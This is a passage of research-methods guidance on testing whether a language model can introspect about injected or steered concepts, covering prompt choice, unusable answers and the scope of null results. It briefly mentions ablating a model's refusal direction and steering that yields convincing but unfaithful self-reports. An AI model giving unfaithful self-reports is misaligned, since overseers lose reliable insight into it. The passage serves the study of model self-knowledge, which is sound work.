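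Prompt wording could also hide an effect. In the same study, when the prompt included a poetic document, an injection lowered the model's probability of saying "yes" from a starting value of 47%, the reverse of the usual result. Averaging over several prompts could therefore cancel out opposite effects. The experimenter should choose a handful of wordings beforehand and report the results for all of them, because trying new ones until the rating moves would eventually produce a false positive.

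An experimenter might also try to elicit a self-report by removing the model's refusal direction or adding a vector trained to encourage introspective reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* warns that both methods could produce more convincing but unfaithful self-reports. If the rating moves only after one of these changes, the experimenter has to repeat the unsteered, user and random-vector conditions with that change in place.

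Unusable answers can create a false null result or hide a real one. Lederman and Mahowald reasonably left garbled and off-topic replies out of their detection rates, but the remaining replies may not be typical. In *Don't Ask*, only 48% of one small model's steered answers about focus began with a digit. If rightward steering makes the model refuse whenever it would otherwise have chosen "conservative", the remaining ratings will look unchanged. The experimenter should therefore compare ratings only at doses with similar shares of unusable answers.

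A precise null result that passes these checks would apply only to the model, vector and layer tested. The same model might still be able to describe its politics accurately after writing a few paragraphs.
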